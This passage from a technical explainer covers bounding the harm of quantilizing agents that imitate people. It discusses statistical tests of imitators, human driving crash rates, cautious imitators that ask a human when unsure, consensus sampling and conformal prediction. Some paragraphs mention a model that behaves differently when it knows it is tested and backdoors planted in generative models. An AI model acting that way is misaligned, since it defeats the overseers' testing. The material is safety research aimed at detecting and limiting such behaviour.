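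Claims about the human expected cost also need evidence. If every harm has a cost of 1, showing that people's expected cost is at most 0.000001 takes about three million observations without harm.

### Classifier and betting tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations came from the same distribution. One such test compares how often each class of action occurs in the two sets, but it finds only differences between the classes the designer thought to define. In a classifier test, the designer trains a model to tell human actions from the imitator's, then tests it on new actions. If it does better than chance, the distributions differ.

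A classifier's overall accuracy at telling human actions from the imitator's is a poor measure of rare errors. With equal numbers of actions from each, the best classifier is right with probability 1/2 plus half the total variation distance. If the imitator's only error is 0.0001 of misplaced probability, that accuracy is 50.005%, and detecting such a small advantage over chance would take hundreds of millions of actions.

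It is better to check the actions that the classifier is most confident came from the imitator. If a useless classifier picked five actions, the chance that all five came from the imitator would be only 1 in 32. A sample of 67,000 imitator actions has an 80% chance of containing at least five spurious ones, but the classifier has to recognize them after seeing only a handful in training. If it finds none, that could be because it is weak.

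The betting game described earlier can also test whether M(A) is at most R × H(A) for every set of actions A. The designer mixes human and imitator actions in equal numbers and lets the bettor stake part of its capital on each guess that an action came from the imitator. A stake of 1 should gain 1/R if the guess is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. If the inequality holds for every A, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the bettor's capital ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%.

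At R = 2, a bettor that stakes everything on actions people never take grows its capital by half each time one appears, so it needs eight of them to have enough evidence. A single case of a human taking such an action would bankrupt it, so a cautious bettor stakes less and takes longer. The bettor can change its strategy as it learns, and the designer can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. A test with a fixed sample size doesn't allow early stopping, because checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm.

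### Testing the actions the quantilizer selects

Random samples from the imitator M rarely contain its mistakes, but a quantilizer can make them much more common. Suppose M gives spurious actions a total probability of 0.0001, and those actions score highest. A random sample of 300 actions from M then has a 3% chance of including a spurious one. At q = 0.01, about 1% of the quantilizer's actions are spurious, so a sample of 300 from the quantilizer has a 95% chance of including one.

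If reviewers find nothing wrong with 300 selected actions, the designer can conclude that the agent takes recognizably bad actions less than 1% of the time in situations like these. Reviewers would have to examine 30,000 random samples to get the same assurance in the worst case, where mistakes score highest. Reviewing selected actions takes a hundredth of the human work but about the same computation, since the agent draws roughly 100 samples for each action it selects.

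The designer can also run the betting test on selected actions. The condition is then that Q(A) is at most H(A)/q, so at q = 0.01 a correct stake of 1 gains only 0.01. Suppose 5% of the selected actions belong to a class that people never choose. A bettor that stakes everything on that class needs about 300 correct bets, which takes about 6,000 selected actions and as many human ones. The rule of three gives the same figure. If 5% of the agent's actions are in a class, at least 0.05% of people's actions must be in it for the condition to hold, which is unlikely if 6,000 human records contain no such action.

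A classifier could easily distinguish selected actions from ordinary human ones, because the selected ones score higher. Comparing the selected actions with the top-scoring 1% of human records is fairer, because a quantilizer with a perfect imitator would match the distribution of those records. Only 760 of the 76,000 human records would be in that group, so the comparison can reveal common mistakes but not very rare ones.

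Random samples are still necessary, because a test of selected actions applies only to the score and q that the designer used. Mistakes that ranked low under the old score could rank high under a different one, and a smaller q could make rarer mistakes common among the selected actions.

### Rare events in human driving

Researchers have recorded enough driving to count some rare and costly human errors. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study followed 100 vehicles for a year, over about 2 million miles, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026). The rates below are calculated from the study's counts, as given in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020).

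| Event | Count | Average miles between events |
|---|---|---|
| Critical incident | 8,295 | 240 |
| Near-crash | 761 | 2,600 |
| Crash | 82 | 24,000 |
| Anything that never happened | 0 | more than 670,000 (rule of three) |

People crashed 82 times, which puts a lower limit on their true crash rate of about 68 crashes over the same distance. If an imitator crashed at the measured human rate in a long simulation, the ratio of its crash rate to the true human rate would be at most about 1.2. The ratio for one particular kind of crash could be much higher.

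The imitator's events must also meet the same definition as the human ones. The simulation in *A Game-Theoretic Model* counts a near-crash whenever a collision index exceeds 0.5, and the paper cautions that its rates can't be compared directly with the field data because they depend on the chosen thresholds. Rates can differ even between field studies. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes a larger study, SHRP 2, with 34.5 million miles of driving and about 7,000 verified near-crashes, or about one per 4,900 miles. That is little more than half the rate in the 100-Car study.

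Few records show in detail how drivers behave just before something goes wrong. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning* obtained only 180 usable conflict sequences from the 2 million miles. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) argues that because such records are scarce, existing driver models probably miss the long tail of risky behavior. It proposes a power-law curve that fits both common and rare behavior. Such a curve could supply the missing lower limit on H for a maneuver nobody recorded, but only if human behavior also follows the curve beyond the data.

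Another approach is to correct a simulation with crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that a simulation can reproduce ordinary driving and still get the rate of dangerous events wrong. The method scales the probability of each human error until the simulated crashes match real ones, assuming that an error causes crashes in proportion to how often it occurs. Crash statistics cover far more human driving than any set of recorded trips. But several errors can contribute to one type of crash, so the totals might match even if the simulated drivers look away too often and tailgate too rarely. A quantilizer whose score rewarded looking away would make that error even more common.

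### Errors that testing can miss

Reviewers can count only the harm they recognize. If they catch one harmful action in 10, finding none in 30,000 sampled actions limits the true rate to 0.001 instead of 0.0001. A designer can estimate the catch rate by slipping known harmful actions into the sample, but only for kinds of harm already known. Angell and colleagues warn that automated judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm they don't detect.

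Comparing frequencies helps with part of this problem. If an imitator makes an odd-looking trade ten times as often as people do, a classifier can flag it even if nobody knows that the trade destabilizes the market. But if neither people nor a classifier can tell harmful trades from harmless ones, no test can count the harmful ones. The estimate of human expected cost also omits unrecognized harm from people's own trades, so the cost bound, which is a multiple of that estimate, may be too low.

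Sampling also fails if the model behaves differently when it is being tested, as a predictor with its own aims might. Thirty thousand good actions in tests the model can recognize put no limit on what it does elsewhere. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include any the model might receive in deployment. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

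A search for bad inputs might never find the one that triggers the behavior. Wu and Hilton compare this to a cryptographic hash function. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. They therefore want methods that work from a model's internal activations, without an example of an input that triggers the behavior. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops such a method for networks with random weights, but a designer would need one that works for the long outputs of a large, trained language model.

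## Imitators that abstain or ask a human when unsure

Human records can't put an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of an action that never appears in them, but an imitator that can decline to act can avoid this problem. Such an imitator takes an action only as often as every plausible model of the person allows, and leaves the remaining decisions to the person. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) defined an imitator of this kind and proved limits on how much its behavior can differ from the person's. Cohen and colleagues later recommended it for KL-limited agents, because an ordinary Bayesian imitator can't rule actions out in unfamiliar situations.

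### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Like the Bayesian imitator in the trader example, this one keeps a weighted set of candidate models of the person, but it doesn't average their predictions. At each decision, it follows three steps.

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
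3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose.

The designer sets α between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator more cautious.

Suppose a clerk deals with customers who pay late, and an imitator has three models of the clerk. The figures are made up.

| | Weight | Send a reminder | Phone the customer | Threaten to sue | Ask the clerk |
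|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | |
| Plain mixture | | 0.620 | 0.314 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Lowest probability, α = 0.2 | | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Lowest probability, α = 0.005 | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

At α = 0.2, model 3 drops out because its weight of 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the total weight of 1. The other two models nearly agree, so the imitator asks the clerk only 11% of the time. At α = 0.005, all three models stay, and the imitator asks 60% of the time.

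If threats recover the most money, a quantilizer that draws from the plain mixture with q = 0.05 threatens every customer, because the mixture gives threats a probability of 0.066. A quantilizer that draws from either cautious imitator never threatens anyone. If model 1 is correct, a quantilizer with the clerk's true probabilities would recover more money by making threats 20% of the time.

In the trader example, an imitator with α = 0.001 would keep both the steady model and the switching model. When an emergency closed the exchange, no action would be possible under both models, so the imitator would ask the trader.

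### What the theorems guarantee

All the theorems assume that one of the candidates is exactly the person's true policy. Its starting weight is w. There can be infinitely many candidates, as long as they can be listed one by one. The person's behavior can vary and depend on everything that has happened so far. Unlike earlier theory on imitation, the results don't require the environment to restart after a mistake.

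Under Theorem 2, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the kept set is at most α/w. The reciprocal of the true model's weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average when the person acts, so by a standard result the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it doesn't, the true model's weight is at least α, which is enough to stay in the set. If model 3 is the true clerk, the chance of dropping it is at most 5% for α = 0.005, but there is no guarantee for α = 0.2. The imitator with α = 0.2 has dropped model 3 and sends reminders three times as often as that clerk would.

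As long as the true model stays in the set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action can't be higher than the true one. So M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action a, where M(a) is the probability that the imitator takes the action without asking and H(a) is the probability that the human takes it.

Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at each decision, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

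(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this is finite, questions must become rarer, though they may never stop. For example, a θ of 1/√t at decision t would be consistent with the theorem, and the imitator would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 decisions and about 2,000 in its first million.

The limit is very loose. For the clerk, with α = 0.005 and w = 0.1, it is about 6 billion. Since θ³ is never more than 1, the theorem doesn't rule out the imitator asking a question at each of the first 6 billion decisions.

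The remaining theorems compare the whole system with the person, and they hold if the true model stays in the set. According to Theorem 3, the difference between the imitator's probabilities and the person's shrinks toward zero. According to Theorem 4, reverse KL over t decisions grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so the average per decision tends to zero. Theorem 4 also assumes that the person and the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

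Reverse KL isn't zero, because when the imitator asks, the person might choose an action that the imitator could also have taken by itself. The action's total probability is then M(a) + θH(a), which is at most (1 + θ)H(a). If the imitator has an 11% chance of asking, no action is more than 1.11 times as likely as it is for the person.

Theorem 5 bounds the chance of a bad event over many decisions, given how unlikely the event is when the person acts alone. It doesn't assume a maximum cost, but it is even looser than Theorem 1. With the clerk's numbers, it guarantees at most a 1% chance of an event over a single decision only if the event's probability under the clerk is about 10⁻³⁶⁷⁵ or less. The factor of 1 + θ is far more useful for a single decision.

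The imitator did much better in a simulation than these limits suggest. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. A client quits once the evidence is 100 to 1 that the choices don't follow their preferred probabilities. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of 487 questions per run, about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, Theorem 1 gives a limit of more than 10⁵⁰ here. But the candidates included the true travel agent by design, so the simulation doesn't test the assumption hardest to meet.

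### Restoring the 1/q bound

A quantilizer can use this imitator without rescaling its probabilities. It keeps the best-scoring actions until their probabilities under M, exactly as they stand, add up to q. Then

Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q,

and the expected cost is at most 1/q times the human expected cost. This is Taylor's original bound, stated relative to people, with no R or δ for imitation error.

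Let S be the total probability that the imitator gives to acting without asking. If S is less than q, the quantilizer takes each action a with probability M(a)/q and asks the person with the remaining probability, 1 − S/q. The person's choices then add at most the ordinary human cost, without the factor of 1/q.

An engineer might instead divide the probabilities by S so that they add up to 1, then keep the top fraction q. Each action's probability can then be as high as H(a)/(Sq), so the cost bound rises by a factor of 1/S. A third option is to ask the person with probability 1 − S and run the rescaled quantilizer the rest of the time. The quantilizer then takes each action with probability at most S × H(a)/(Sq), which is H(a)/q again. The table gives the largest possible multiple of the human cost at q = 0.05.

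| How the quantilizer uses the imitator | S = 0.89 | S = 0.40 | S = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an absolute probability of q | 20 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Rescale and never ask | 22.5 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Ask with probability 1 − S, otherwise rescale | 20.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

Rescaling is therefore most dangerous where the models disagree most, which is where the designer most needs the bound. An agent that keeps an absolute probability of q asks very few questions, because it asks only when S falls below q. But the models' weights change only when the person acts, so this agent also learns little. Under the third option, the agent asks as often as the imitator does, and the bound is slightly higher.

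The designer must still allow for an α/w chance that the true model has dropped out. For one selection, this adds at most (α/w)C to the bound, where C is the maximum cost. Selection doesn't magnify this term, because whether the model drops out depends on what the person did, not on which actions score well. With C = 1, a cost bound of about 0.001 requires α to be at most about w/1000. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda similarly advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

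A KL-limited agent must also be able to abstain. If the kept models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability, so no action satisfies the limit. Cohen and colleagues suggest assigning zero utility to any sequence in which the agent abstains, which encourages it to act whenever the limit allows.

Disagreement between models accumulates over long plans. Suppose an imitator has models 1 and 2 of the clerk, and a plan consists of 20 independent choices with the same probabilities each time. If the imitator uses the lowest probability at each step, its probabilities for all possible plans add up to 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. By 26 steps the total is below 0.05, and a quantilizer with q = 0.05 has to start asking a human. The designer can instead have the imitator use the lowest probability that any model gives to the whole plan. This still can't exceed the human probability,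 and the total over 20 steps is about 55%, because a model that gives a plan less probability at one step often gives it more at another.

### Building one from several networks

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, found a way to apply the lowest-probability rule to whole outputs without listing them all. It needs only a group of models that can generate outputs and compute the probability of any given output. In its most cautious form, the method picks a model at random, draws one output from it, and accepts the output with probability

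(lowest probability any model gives it)/(average probability across the models).

The method draws each output with the average probability, so the chance of drawing and accepting it equals the lowest probability. After a rejection, the method can abstain or try again. With up to r rounds, it abstains with probability (1 − S)^r, and no output's probability exceeds r times the lowest one. The number of rounds therefore plays the same role as R in the cost bound. For the clerk with all three models, abstention falls from 60% with one round to 36% with two, while each action becomes 1.6 times as probable. With unlimited rounds, that factor is 2.5, the same as for rescaling.

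Less cautious forms average the two or more lowest probabilities, assuming that at least that many of the models are safe. The researchers tested one such form on an image generator, using two sources that sampled normally and one that hid a made-up credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number, though with so few prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. These abstention rates are lower than they would be with normal sources that differed, because both normal sources were the same model and agreed perfectly.

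The outputs of separately trained language models may overlap very little. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so the method could abstain almost every time it is asked for a long business plan. They expect it to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision.

A quantilizer's cost bound also requires that, for each action, at least one network doesn't overstate how often people take it. Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of overstating a given action's probability. If their errors are independent, all five overstate it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the error comes from a gap in the records they all learned from, all five may overstate it together, and the lowest of their probabilities is still too high. Similarly, Kalai and his coauthors say their method can stop a backdoor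 planted in one model but offers little protection against prompts that make many models misbehave. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can also sharply reduce the method's security, and proposes a version that tracks how often the group accepts outputs and excludes models that seem unsafe for the task.

Roboticists have used ensembles more simply, by handing control to the demonstrator whenever the networks disagree enough. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe one such system, by Menda and colleagues, that made imitation more robust. They also describe a system by Hoque and colleagues in which the robot starts asking questions when its estimated error rises above a threshold and stops when the error falls below a lower one. This robot interrupts the person less often but asks more questions in total.

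A disagreement threshold doesn't keep the probability of each action below the probability that the human would take it. If the disagreement among the clerk's three models falls below the threshold, an agent that follows their average still gives threats a probability of 0.066. Cohen and colleagues think ensembles may be a step toward the imitator they want, but are reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

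### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's guess into a set of actions that should contain the person's action with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The size of the set depends on how far the model's past guesses were from what the person did. A robot can then ask for help when the set is large.

This is harder in interactive imitation, where the robot sees the expert's action only when it asks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the method to this intermittent feedback and combines it with DAgger. The robot also uses its uncertainty to detect when the expert's behavior has changed, and then asks for more feedback. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses conformal prediction to decide when to query an expert.

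Coverage of this kind ensures that the set rarely misses what the person does, but a quantilizer needs protection from the opposite error, which is including actions the person would never take. For example, a set of every possible action has perfect coverage, but a quantilizer choosing from it could pick the worst action.

An agent can avoid this by acting only when the set contains a single action, but the 95% is an average over all situations. If a fifth of the sets contain a single action, and all the misses are among them, the agent differs from the person in 25% of the decisions it makes alone.

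### Asking for help far from familiar situations

An agent can also decide whether to ask by measuring how far its current situation is from those where the person has already shown it what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can query a mentor and tries to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. Each situation is a list of n numbers. They assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance d apart, copying the action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ld, for some constant L.

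This assumption alone is not enough. They proved that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, they divide the possible situations into so many sections that the agent never asks about most of them, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the agent can reduce both its extra risk and its rate of questions to zero over time.

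*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to tasks in which the agent must also earn reward and its actions can have permanent effects. A learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random so that it keeps learning.

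Over T steps, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. Its chance of asking at random is exactly T^(−1/(2n+2)), compared with T^(−1/(4n+2)) for the 2024 algorithm. The rates in the table cover only these random questions.

| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | 2024 algorithm, a million steps | 2025 algorithm, a million steps | Steps for the 2025 rate to reach 1% |
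|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Describing office work would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. They also assume that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to giving it a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

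Their mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, so a quantilizer would have nothing to select from. A designer could instead let it choose among the actions the mentor took in nearby situations. If those situations are all within a distance ε of the current one, local generalization implies that each action adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe at that step. This bound holds whatever the actions score, so selection doesn't multiply the added risk. But the bound depends on how the designer describes a situation. If the description of a junction omits the traffic light, a junction with a red light and the same junction with a green light are at distance zero, and local generalization is false.

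### Imperfect candidates and unavailable people

No trained network models a person exactly, so in practice the true model is not among the candidates. The earlier cost bound for the condition with R and δ still applies if one of the kept models satisfies that condition, because the lowest probability then satisfies it too.

However, Theorem 2 doesn't ensure that such a model stays in the set. Models with low forward KL get more weight, but they can still put spurious mass on dangerous actions. A safer model that predicts ordinary behavior slightly worse could lose weight and drop out of the set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that their imitator rarely causes a bad event if the best available approximation rarely does, but they left the proof to others.

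The designer also has to choose α without knowing w. If α is too high, the true model may drop out, and if it is too low, the imitator may ask constantly. When the designer sets α to a fixed fraction of w, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so halving w makes it about 16 times as high. Letting the person make all the early decisions can help by raising the true model's weight. If models holding half of the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action at each decision, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time and is about a thousand times as high after ten decisions. The gain is much smaller if the models behave almost identically at first.

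Nobody can compute the ideal imitator in practice when the set of candidate programs is broad, and Cohen and colleagues call how to approximate it tractably an open question. Consensus sampling can apply the lowest-probability rule to a few networks with little computation, but the designer still has to find networks whose lowest probability is never above the human's.

Finally, someone has to answer the agent's questions. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks about 11% of them, that person has 1,100 questions to answer, mostly about cases where the models disagree. The guarantees assume that the person answers as they would have acted without the agent, but someone working through hundreds of difficult cases might choose less carefully. The agent also needs a safe way to wait when nobody is available. This is harder for an agent driving on a motorway, where it can't just stop,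 than for one imitating a clerk, which can leave a late payment until the morning.
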